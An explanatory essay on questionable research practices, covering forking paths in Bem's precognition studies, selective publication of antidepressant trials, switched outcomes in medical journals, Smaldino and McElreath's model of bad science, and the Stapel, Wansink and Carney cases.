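In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments that appeared to show that college students could sense the future. In the first, 100 students guessed whether a picture would later appear on the left or the right of a computer screen. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance (p = 0.01). For other pictures they did no better than chance, and men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

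Gelman and Loken list other results that would have supported the hypothesis equally well. The students might have beaten chance on all the pictures together, or only on the non-erotic ones because the erotic ones distracted them. Men might have done better with erotic pictures and women with romantic ones. An improvement during the session would have counted as learning, and a decline as fatigue.

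Bem and two statisticians replied that the hypothesis had not come from exploring the data. In earlier experiments, people had reportedly become physically aroused a few seconds before they saw an erotic picture, but not before a calm one. Bem had therefore predicted success with the erotic pictures and left the others as an open question. They wrote that none of the nine experiments needed a correction for multiple analyses.

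Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives, but they think the prediction was less specific than it sounds. If the students had done significantly worse than chance on the erotic pictures, the same theory could have explained the result as arousal interfering with precognition. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, so a researcher can firmly hold the scientific hypothesis even though the statistical one they test depends on the data.

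Chance false positives from tests fixed in advance are a poor explanation for Bem's many significant results. If precognition doesn't exist and each of his nine experiments had one such test, two or more would have come out significant only about 7 percent of the time. But his paper could look the same whether he tried many comparisons and kept the best, ran a single comparison suggested by the data, or left out failed experiments. Even his critics are inconsistent about which he did. The American Scientist version first describes Bem as able to keep looking until he found what he was after, which sounds like fishing, and then finds no reason to doubt his own account.

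Gelman and Loken report that independent attempts to repeat Bem's experiments failed. This counts heavily against precognition, but it does not show how Bem got his results, because false positives fail to replicate whether they come from fishing or forking.

Researchers sometimes report a fork themselves. Gelman and Loken also discuss a study of whether stronger men are more inclined to defend their own economic interests. According to its supplement, the key result was not significant among Americans on the original questionnaire, but became significant after the researchers removed two questions that had worked badly in the United States. Removing them may well have been sensible, but nobody can know whether the researchers would have done so if the original result had been significant. Readers of the supplement can at least raise that question, while readers of Bem's paper have no such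 disclosure to prompt them.

### Should analyses that nobody ran count?

The psychologist Mark Rubin thinks that critics should not count tests that were never run. In 2017 he accepted that forks raise the error rate in the standard theory of testing, but he compared this to making a choice in our universe and having to answer for other choices in alternative ones. Rubin (2023) goes further in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, arguing that an error rate belongs to the particular claim a researcher makes. If the psychologist who tested the training claims only that it helped the younger volunteers, the relevant false positive rate is the one across an imaginary series of studies in which she always tests the younger volunteers, which is 5 percent. The figure of 9.75 percent would apply only if she claimed that training worked in at least one of the two age groups.

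Rubin is right about the imaginary series, but published results come from a different one. The psychologist tests the younger volunteers only when they show the larger gap, and in those studies a useless training programme passes the test 9.75 percent of the time. When the older volunteers show the larger gap, a test on the younger ones would be significant only 0.25 percent of the time, but she never runs it. Rubin's 5 percent is the average of these two rates. A reader who sees a result for younger volunteers is always looking at the first kind of study, so the relevant false-positive rate is 9.75 percent.

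In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin draws an analogy with drug testing in sport. If officials test 20 athletes and announce only the one positive result, the test is no less accurate for the athlete who failed it. That seems right for 20 different people, but the rival analyses in a forked study usually bear on one question, such as whether training improves memory. A closer comparison would be a laboratory that takes several samples from one athlete and tests only the one that looks darkest.

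The philosopher Deborah Mayo had defended the opposing view before Rubin's later papers. Mayo (2016) writes that error probabilities take account of outcomes that could have occurred but did not. She adds that selection is a problem less because of long-run error rates than because nobody can say that the particular study guarded well against a mistake. Rubin answers that this applies the error rate of a family of tests to a single test within it. In the example of the two age groups, however, the 9.75 percent rate holds for the younger volunteers taken alone, whenever the researcher tests them.

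Gelman and Loken's simpler argument is that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, because it describes the results that chance alone might have produced. They admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they would have done with other data, but anyone who relies on a p-value has already agreed to consider datasets that never occurred, and must then consider how the researcher would have analysed them. The American Statistical Association declared that readers need to know how many analyses a researcher ran, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that even this was not enough.

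Rubin argues more convincingly that nobody can calculate the true error rate of a forked study, because nobody can list every path a researcher might have taken. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, including the 5 percent.

He also suggests using Bayesian methods to avoid the problem. These start from a prior judgement of how plausible each possible effect is and update it on the observed data. Gelman and Loken try this on Bem's first experiment. If every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible beforehand, the data make it more than 99 percent probable that the students could beat chance. But that is a strange assumption, because nobody had ever established conditions under which people could reliably do so. A proper Bayesian analysis would also have to use all the comparisons, including the disappointing ones, rather than only the headline result.

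The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Rubin accepts that selective reporting can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the world. Rubin calls these theoretical errors to distinguish them from statistical ones, but the distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to pay for a month of memory training.

### What a sincere denial leaves open

Gelman and Loken imagine three responses from the researchers they criticise. Some might concede that their evidence is weaker than they had thought. Others might insist that they would have run exactly the same analysis on any data. Without a record from before the study, Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because researchers on the same topic make such different choices. A third group might admit that other data would have led to another analysis, but say they simply reported what they found. Gelman and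 Loken have some sympathy with this, but point out that these researchers can no longer use the p-value to claim that a result like theirs would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

A researcher who says she did not fish for results usually knows better than anyone what she did, but she is much less able to say what she would have done with different data. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that talk of misdeeds does harm in two ways. Critics seem to accuse honest scientists of cheating, and honest scientists conclude that their methods must be fine because they did not cheat.

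Forking does not necessarily make a result wrong. It matters little when the effect is large, the sample is big and the measurements are precise, because most reasonable analyses will then give the same result. *A response to Andrew Gelman* defends another paper against the charge of forking by arguing that the effect is easy to find in the data. This is therefore a better defense than denying that the researchers fished for the result.

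New data are a stronger test. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists were more likely than moderates to see shades of grey as black or white. They had a theory and a large, significant effect, and could have published the result. Instead they fixed the analysis in advance and collected a large new sample. If the effect was as large as the first study suggested, the second had a 99 percent chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

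## Selective reporting by authors, journals and whole fields

Nosek, Spies and Motyl chose to report their p-value of 0.59, but many disappointing results are never published. Selective reporting means publishing some outcomes, analyses or studies and leaving out others because of how they turned out. It can mislead even when researchers fixed every analysis in advance, because the selection happens later, when somebody decides what to publish.

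Suppose that before her study, the psychologist had recorded recall of words as the main outcome and recall of faces, numbers and stories as secondary outcomes. After the month of training, only recall of faces shows a significant difference. She could leave numbers and stories out of her paper, which is omitting outcomes. She could present faces as the main outcome and mention words only in passing, which is outcome switching. She could also write an introduction arguing that such training should improve recall of faces, as if she had predicted this from the start. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing in 1998, short for hypothesising after the results are known. If recall of faces had shown no significant difference either, she might have left the whole study unpublished. When many researchers do that, or journals reject such studies, positive results become overrepresented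 in the literature, which is known as publication bias.

| Practice | What readers don't learn | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting outcomes | That the study measured something else | Authors, and editors who want a shorter paper |
| Switching outcomes | Which result was meant to be the test | Authors, and reviewers or editors who ask for new outcomes |
| HARKing | That the hypothesis came from the results | Authors |
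| Not publishing a study | That the study took place | Authors and sponsors who never submit it, editors and reviewers who reject it |

HARKing does the most damage when it hides other selective reporting. If training does nothing and the four outcomes are independent, at least one will be significant 18.5 percent of the time. A reader who believes that the psychologist predicted an effect on faces will think the risk of a false positive was 5 percent. HARKing can also happen with a single test. If the trained group had recalled significantly fewer words, she could have claimed that she expected training to tire people out. Her false positive rate would still be 5 percent, but readers would wrongly credit her theory with having predicted the result. Forming a hypothesis from the results is a normal part of research, and it misleads nobody if researchers disclose it.

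### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in journals

It is usually impossible to count the studies that were never published. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The protocol specifies the main outcome and the analysis in advance. The company must later report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

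Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They looked for an article on each trial and, when they found none, sent the manufacturer a certified letter. The FDA had judged some trials "questionable", mostly because the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several others.

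| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94 percent) presented their trials as positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive. Unpublished trials and misreported ones contributed about equally to the gap. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73 percent) to be positive, so non-publication raised the share from 51 to 73 percent, and misreporting raised it from 73 to 94 percent. In all 11 misreported trials, the drug had not significantly beaten placebo on the outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than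 a more favourable one.

The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, on the same scale that gave 0.34 for the memory study. For each of the 12 drugs, the effect was larger in the journals, by 11 to 69 percent. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its FDA trials, so selective reporting did not account for the whole benefit. But doctors who weighed that benefit against side effects were using a figure about a third too high.

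The FDA's files don't show whether companies held trials back or journals rejected them. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials, so some of the 23 trials they classed as unpublished had probably appeared in some form.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, 7 (47 percent) were published as not positive, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs on the update's slightly different count. Six remained unpublished. The manufacturer of desvenlafaxine combined the other two in one article, which handled dropouts differently from the protocol and reported a significant pooled result first. The separate,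 non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section.

The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older ones, but the exaggeration disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The team credits much of the improvement to rules that made companies register trials publicly, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have been enough on their own.

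### COMPare and the switched outcomes

Registration helps only if somebody compares the register with the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes after a trial has started if the article reports the change and gives the reasons, so the team counted only undeclared changes. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

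Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the main outcomes that researchers had specified in advance, and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without identifying them as new.

These figures measure poor reporting, and bias is harder to establish. A researcher who changes an outcome before anyone knows which patients received the drug can't be choosing it for its result, and one trial team defended itself on roughly those grounds. COMPare counted the team's changes anyway, because the article had not declared them. The best evidence that switching tends to help the result comes from a 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite. Eight studies in that review examined the effect on significance and found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

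The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 20 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| JAMA | 11 | 0 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5, online |
| BMJ | 2 | 2, online |

The New England Journal replied that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT. It also said that it lacked the space to report every outcome, although its articles had added an average of about three undeclared outcomes per trial. It suggested that readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves. JAMA thought that the people who run a registry should deal with errors in it. The editors of Annals wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship" and warned readers not to rely on COMPare's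 assessments. The editors were right that a plan can turn out to be bad, but CONSORT already allows for that. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the BMJ.

Some replies also show editors taking part in the selection. The New England Journal said it added data according to the judgement of its reviewers and editors, and Annals said peer review sometimes leads to requests for outcomes that were not in the protocol.

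In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from researchers. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and eight clearly admitted a specific discrepancy. Others said that their motives were good, that trials are hard work, or that the main finding would have been the same. Three teams apologised for not updating the registry afterwards to match their article, though doing so would have hidden the switch. Goldacre and colleagues could not tell how many replies came from genuine misunderstanding and how many from a wish to get through one round of criticism. They found it easy to declare such changes themselves, and disclosed in COMPare's report that they had added two outcomes that were not in its protocol.

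### Null results in political science

Antidepressant research is a small field with unusually good records. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined nearly all of political science. They used a language model to read 101,475 articles published in 156 journals between 2010 and 2024. They had first checked on several hundred articles that the model missed less than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94 percent reported a significant result in the abstract. Only 1.7 percent reported just null results, meaning tests that failed to reach significance. That share hardly changed over the 15 years. It was 2.3 percent in the three top journals and 6.3 percent among preregistered studies.

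To estimate how many null results there should have been, Briggs and colleagues took an average power of 25 percent from earlier research and assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses that political scientists test are true. The chance that a test finds nothing is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

A study with five independent tests, each with an 80 percent chance of finding nothing significant, would have no significant results 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If every study with a significant result gets published, a study without one can have only about a 4 percent chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. Other plausible assumptions about power and the number of tests also give very low chances.

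The other 96 percent of null results include unpublished ones, but also some that researchers will have p-hacked into significance and some that they will have left out of the abstract. Briggs and colleagues can't separate what authors and journals do at each step between running a test and printing the abstract, but they describe two studies that had better records. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed survey experiments run through a single programme and found that null results went unpublished largely because researchers never wrote them up. Brodeur and colleagues obtained confidential records of submissions to a journal and found that the test statistics already bunched suspiciously when the manuscripts arrived, and that peer review changed little. Authors therefore seem to do much of the selecting, perhaps because they expect that editors would do it if they didn't.

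### How poor methods spread without anyone choosing them

Someone has to decide to leave a study unpublished, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, describe a kind of selection that requires no such decision. The laboratories in their model never cheat or adjust their methods to get ahead. Poor methods still spread, because the laboratories that publish most have the most imitators and train the most students.

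The simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Care takes time, so in each round a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

One in ten of the new hypotheses is true. A laboratory has power W to detect a true one, and its false positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. A laboratory's chance of publishing in any round is therefore h × (0.1W + 0.9α). With power fixed at 0.8, this gives:

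| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each round, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The program picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most credit for its publications becomes the parent. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change. All the laboratories start at an effort of 75. Laboratories with lower effort publish more, so they become parents more often. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings come to dominate the literature.

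In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, replication slowed the decline in laboratories' effort but did not prevent it. Laboratories earned credit for repeating published studies, and the original laboratory lost 100 times the value of a paper if its result failed to replicate. Effort still fell to the minimum even when half of all studies were replications. The heavy penalties made careful laboratories better off on average, but some careless ones escaped by luck and scored highest of all, so new laboratories kept inheriting their methods.

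The program for Smaldino and McElreath's model contained an honest error. In runs where laboratories' tendency to replicate could evolve, the program kept using the starting rate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model and found a brief burst of replication that the original had missed, but the original conclusions still held. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) then published a correction.

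How well the model applies to real science depends on its assumptions, most importantly that journals reject negative results. If they published everything, a laboratory with an effort of 15 would produce only 22 percent more papers than one with an effort of 75, instead of about 155 percent more. The less careful laboratory would still publish more because care takes time.

The model also assumes that careers depend on the number of papers, and there is some evidence for this. Evolutionary biologists whom France's national research agency hired in 2013 had 22 publications on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. However, *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) points out that the argument holds only if each additional paper reduces scientific merit. Scientists who join more collaborations can lengthen their publication lists without doing worse work. Smaldino and McElreath themselves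 accept that many committees try to judge quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to offset the pressure. That concession is hard to reconcile with their claim that existing incentives will "necessarily" degrade research.

Other assumptions seem to matter less. Choosing the best of ten laboratories makes for harsh competition, but *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, a follow-up model from 2019, gave only slightly milder results when every laboratory could become a parent in proportion to its publications. The original model also keeps journals' preferences fixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) lets evaluators adapt too, and works out when their choices reinforce those of authors.

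The model shows that selection could produce bad methods, but not that it did. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24 percent, and it did not improve over those five decades even though statisticians kept asking for larger samples. Selection would explain why their advice didn't raise power, but so would habit or the cost of recruiting people. And methods in the model's laboratories get worse over time, whereas the reviews show no trend.

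### Good reasons and a misleading record

Most people who made these decisions could give a respectable reason for them. Journals have limited space, some trials go wrong, and hiring committees have to compare applicants somehow. A critic who examined only one of these decisions could seldom show that it was bad.

The pattern across many decisions is harder to defend. If flaws or lack of space kept antidepressant trials out of the journals, they should have kept out positive trials too. Yet only 1 of the 38 positive trials went unpublished, compared with 22 of the other 36. Even if flawed trials fail more often, that is unlikely to explain so large a difference, especially as the companies had ample money and followed international guidelines when writing their protocols.

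A paper can mislead even when its authors selected nothing. Suppose that 20 laboratories each test a useless memory programme once, with the analysis fixed beforehand, and that journals publish only significant results. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one laboratory will get a publishable result. Its paper can describe everything it did, and a reviewer who checked the data, the code and the original plan would find nothing wrong. The evidence that the programme is useless would be in the other laboratories' files.

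## Does the difference lie in intent?

None of the 20 laboratories meant to mislead anyone, but the one published paper is still misleading, which makes intent seem irrelevant. Yet most people would think worse of a psychologist who deleted a volunteer's data to fool her readers than of one who sincerely believed the volunteer had been ill, even if the two published identical papers. Any account of questionable research practices has to accommodate both reactions.

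### A spectrum, a separate kind or two scales

In *Defining the spectrum of Questionable Research Practices (QRPs)*, written for the UK Research Integrity Office, an advisory body, Kolstoe (2023) describes a single spectrum that runs from honest error through sloppiness to fraud. He opposes a sharp line between misconduct and questionable practices because it implies that the practices are less serious, when they can make results just as untrustworthy. A spectrum also shows how a researcher can slide towards fraud, for instance by starting to cover up small lapses that have accumulated. He recommends better training, reporting guidelines and open data to reduce sloppiness, and rules and penalties to deal with deliberate dishonesty.

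A single line can rank acts by only one quantity, but seriousness involves at least two, blame and harm. A typing error that multiplies a drug dose by ten could kill patients. Inventing thirty volunteers for a study of memory training might do little harm if the training really works about as well as the invented scores suggest. The forger is more to blame, even though the typist's mistake could do more harm.

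Nagy and colleagues instead treat questionable practices as a separate category, since their definition excludes both prohibited practices and random errors. In *Questionable Research Practices: Definition, Detect, and Recommendations for Better Practices* (2015), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives a reason for distinguishing them from fraud. He writes that fraud usually creates false data, while questionable practices usually leave out real data, which can be legitimate unless a researcher does it only where it helps the results.

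Nagy and colleagues' boundary between questionable practices and fraud depends on what a field prohibits, so it moves when the rules change. Schimmack raises the possibility of banning questionable practices, as sports bodies ban doping. If a field did so, p-hacking would no longer fall into Nagy and colleagues' category, but p-hacked papers would be just as misleading as before. The boundary with honest error is also unclear. *Error Culture Community Collection*, an open table of examples from many sciences, lists the failure to report animals lost during an experiment twice in the same words, once as a questionable practice and once as an honest error. This may be an editing slip, but nothing in the description of the act shows which entry is wrong.

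A third approach uses two scales, one for what the researcher knew and one for how far the paper misleads. FORRT's *Questionable Research Practices or Questionable Reporting Practices (QRPs)*, a glossary entry from a network for teaching open science, partly takes this approach by including distortion whether researchers cause it "intentionally or unintentionally". With two scales, the sincere psychologist and the cynical one can differ in what they knew even if their papers mislead equally.

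The best objection to the first scale is that a researcher who never learns why searching for significance is a problem would score better than a colleague who took a course on it. The concept of recklessness partly answers this objection, because someone who ignores an obvious risk can be at fault without knowing the outcome. The scales are also not fully independent, since a forger can produce an effect of any size, while a p-hacker can work only with the data she has. Still, three well-known cases are easier to describe with two scales than with one.

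### What Stapel, Wansink and Carney knew

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, admitted in 2011 to inventing data, and university investigators later found fabricated data in dozens of his papers. He knew the data were false and that his colleagues would condemn him. His papers could still pass for reports of real experiments, because a forger can choose numbers that a successful experiment might produce. Stapel also gave invented data to doctoral students, who analysed them in good faith. Their work misled readers as badly as his did.

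Brian Wansink's case is much harder. He ran Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab and was famous for findings such as people eating more from larger bowls. In a 2016 blog post for aspiring academics, quoted in *Science, we have a systemic problem* (2017), he described giving a visiting doctoral student the data from a "failed study which had null results", carried out at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet. Four papers followed. Emails quoted in *Mindless Researching* (2018) show him telling her to separate out diners in pairs, larger groups, people who ordered alcohol, people who ordered soft drinks, those near the buffet and those far from it, "and so on". She was then to look for links with the number of pizza slices, the number of trips, how full the plates were, and whether people had dessert or a drink.

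Those six groups and five outcomes already give 30 tests. If there were no real effects, 1.5 of the 30 would be significant on average. If the tests were also independent, at least one would be significant 79 percent of the time. Overlap between the groups lowers that figure, but the additional tests implied by "and so on" raise it.

Wansink plainly knew what he had asked the student to do, but it is hard to believe he knew it was wrong, since he published it as career advice. Tim van der Zee, a doctoral student who became one of his main critics, said in KQED's *Cornell Food Researcher's Downfall Raises Larger Questions For Science* that Wansink had described his methods "in a very honest manner".

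The four pizza papers did contain visible flaws, but of a different kind. Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017), in *Statistical heartburn*, found about 150 problems, including sample sizes that conflicted within and between the papers. Some tests had more degrees of freedom than there were diners, which is impossible because the degrees of freedom must be smaller than the sample size. These problems are signs of carelessness. A more careful laboratory could have run the same search without any sign of it appearing in its papers, and the critics learned of this one from the blog.

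In April 2017 Cornell reported no misconduct in the four papers, according to BuzzFeed News' *Scientists Demand To See Cornell's Brian Wansink Misconduct Investigation*. After a formal investigation, the university announced in September 2018 that it had found misconduct, including misreported data, "problematic statistical techniques", poor record-keeping and inappropriate authorship. By the end of October, Wansink had retracted 15 papers and corrected another 15. Cornell's provost then wrote that a faculty committee had found falsified data and reckless conduct, according to WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018).

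In a statement printed in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was “no fraud, no intentional misreporting”* (2018), Wansink denied fraud and intentional misreporting but admitted giving the wrong ages for children in two papers and making typing and statistical errors. He thought only one of these errors might have changed a conclusion. James Heathers, another of his critics, said that such a denial and Cornell's findings were "not mutually exclusive". Heathers is right as far as intent goes, because a person can be reckless about the truth without intending to misreport it. He added that mistakes, carelessness, recklessness and fraud are equally bad for the literature if the papers are untrustworthy.

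Nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the search for subgroups contributed to the verdict. Cornell withheld the full report to protect the people it had interviewed. It promised a summary of a second phase, but none ever appeared, according to *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023) by Nick Brown, who had organised an open letter asking for the report. The second phase covered only federally funded papers, which left out many that critics had questioned. The public record supports only the claim that Cornell found misconduct in a body of work that included a great deal of p-hacking, although people often cite Wansink as the scientist whom p-hacking brought down.

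Dana Carney described her own research choices in unusual detail. In 2010 she, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that adopting an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them more willing to take risks. Cuddy's talk on the subject drew tens of millions of views. In 2016, after a larger study failed to find effects on hormones or risk-taking, Carney posted a statement saying she no longer believed the effect was real. The statement is reproduced in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*.

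She wrote that the data were genuine but flimsy. Her team had tested about 25 people, checked the effect on risk-taking, and then added roughly 10, 7 and 5 more, checking along the way. After five exclusions, 42 people remained. If she was prepared to stop at any of those four points once the result was significant, her false positive rate for that outcome alone was about 10 percent. One statistical test of the effect on risk-taking gave p = 0.052 and a less common one gave p = 0.05. She reported the second, having read that it suited small samples better, and "this was how I convinced myself it was OK". The team had also asked many questions about how powerful people felt and kept the ones that "worked".

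Carney knew about all of these choices when she made them, but checking the results early did not seem like p-hacking to her at the time; "it seemed like saving money". She told Motherboard that what people now call p-hacking was normal then. The 2010 paper could have been identical if she had made the same choices cynically.

Asking what a researcher knew therefore means asking whether she knew what she was doing, whether she thought it was wrong, and whether she thought it was harmful. Carney knew what she had done and thought it acceptable. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn knew their own p-hacking was wrong but thought it harmless and likened it to jaywalking, as *False False Positive Psychology* recounts. Stapel can't have thought his conduct was either acceptable or harmless. A university deciding whether to discipline someone needs to know which of these descriptions fits, and will have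 to find out from emails and interviews, but readers don't need to know this to decide whether to believe a result.

### Which way the mistakes fall

Mistakes can be evidence of selection if there are enough of them. Suppose that over many years the memory psychologist's assistant makes 100 typing errors that matter, half of which help her hypothesis and half of which hurt it. She rechecks the spreadsheet only when a result disappoints her, so she catches 40 of the harmful errors and none of the helpful ones. Her papers end up with 50 helpful errors and 10 harmful ones.

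Each of the 60 surviving errors began as an honest mistake, and the psychologist may be proud of how carefully she checks her work. But the errors no longer cancel out. An auditor could detect this without asking what anybody intended, by counting the errors in each direction and comparing the counts with what chance would produce.

For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) wrote a program, statcheck, and ran it on 258,105 results from eight psychology journals. The program extracts a reported test statistic and its degrees of freedom, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. Half of the articles with such results had at least one p-value that did not match, and about one in eight had an error large enough to move a result across the 0.05 threshold.

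Those large errors tended to make results look significant. They affected 1.56 percent of the results reported as significant and 0.97 percent of those reported as non-significant. This comparison understates the tendency because it groups results by what authors reported. When the team's counts are regrouped by the recalculated values, about 5.6 percent of the results that should have been non-significant were reported as significant, while only about 0.3 percent of those that should have been significant were reported as non-significant.

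This ratio of about 20 to 1 exaggerates the bias. A small slip can easily move a p-value from 0.06 to below 0.05, but many significant results have tiny p-values, and a small slip won't move 0.0001 above 0.05. The program also can't determine which of the printed numbers is wrong. If someone types a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, the correct p-value beside it will look like an error in favour of significance.

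Krawczyk (2015), in *The Search for Significance*, compared errors in reported p-values with what chance would predict. He collected more than 135,000 p-values from five journals of experimental psychology and could recalculate about 27,000 of them, of which 9.2 percent did not match. Random mistakes should mostly raise low p-values, because there is more room above them than below. If a wrong value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a true p-value of 0.054 would have only a 5.4 percent chance of being replaced by a smaller one. Dropping a zero, a common slip that turns 0.067 into 0.67, also raises the value. Yet when the true value was below 0.10, wrongly reported values were more often too low than too high.

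Rounding followed the same pattern. Authors rounded p-values to two decimals 60.6 percent of the time when doing so would make the value smaller, and 52.4 percent of the time when it would make the value larger. Authors must have done much of this selecting themselves, because journals would need a very strong preference for papers with smaller printed values to create the difference alone. Krawczyk calculated how strong for values between 0.02 and 0.03. Two shifts of less than half a percentage point, in one p-value out of the 30 or so in a typical paper, would together have to raise the chance of publication by 74 percent.

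For outright errors, the cause is less certain. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that authors may round down p-values on purpose, may fail to recheck welcome results, or may err equally in both directions, with journals then favouring the errors that make results significant. Krawczyk favours selective checking and self-serving judgement as explanations, and stresses that his data give no evidence of conscious fraud. Neither study recorded what the authors had predicted, so both measure a tendency towards significant results rather than towards results that support the authors' hypotheses. The two usually coincide, but some researchers hope for a null result.

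The direction of errors therefore distinguishes selected errors from random ones, but it doesn't establish guilt. It also applies only to collections of errors. A single p-value of 0.06 printed as 0.04 could have any cause. Even three favourable errors out of three could be luck, since this would happen one time in eight if each error were equally likely to go either way.

### How many researchers admit to it

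Surveys ask people what they did, so they depend on honesty as well as memory. In the 2012 survey of American psychologists, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to encourage honesty by telling one group that a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were. Their scoring formula compared people's answers with their predictions of what others would say, and gave more credit to answers that were more common than the group had predicted. The researchers told a control group only that a donation would be made.

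| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth incentive | Defensibility, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all outcomes | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Stopping early on finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.76 |
| Excluding data after seeing the effect of doing so | 38.2% | 43.4% | 1.61 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.50 |
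| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.16 |

The people who rated whether a practice was defensible had admitted to it themselves. Most of them thought omitting outcomes was defensible and hardly any thought falsification was, so they distinguished sharply between fraud and the other practices. The incentive clearly increased admissions of stopping data collection early and of HARKing. It also appeared to triple admissions of falsification, but so few people admitted to falsification that the increase could easily be chance.

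Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, object that many of the survey questions drew a yes from researchers who had done nothing wrong. Nobody can report every variable in a study, so a careful researcher who runs dozens of side checks should answer yes to the first item. Collecting more data after seeing the results is part of sequential testing, a legitimate method that accounts for repeated looks at the data. Respondents had no way to have such explanations counted.

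Fiedler and Schwarz's main objection is that the earlier survey counted the people who had ever used a practice without asking how often they used it. Their later German survey measured both. About 47 percent of respondents had presented an unexpected finding as predicted, but the practice affected only about 10 percent of published findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22 percent and 3.9 percent.

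The distinction is sound, and a follow-up by John and her colleagues partly supports it. In a survey of 133 people at a conference, those who could answer "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" chose "once or twice" for 64 percent of their admissions. But they also admitted to an average of 6.0 out of 25 practices, compared with 3.8 among people who could answer only yes or no. Apparently, some people in the yes-or-no group answered no to practices they had used once or twice. Yes-or-no surveys may therefore overstate how often researchers use these practices and understate how many researchers have used them.

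More psychologists admitted to HARKing in the German survey than in the American one, even though most other admission rates were lower in Germany. If a tenth of published findings are falsely claimed to have been predicted, anyone who reads widely will come across such claims every week.

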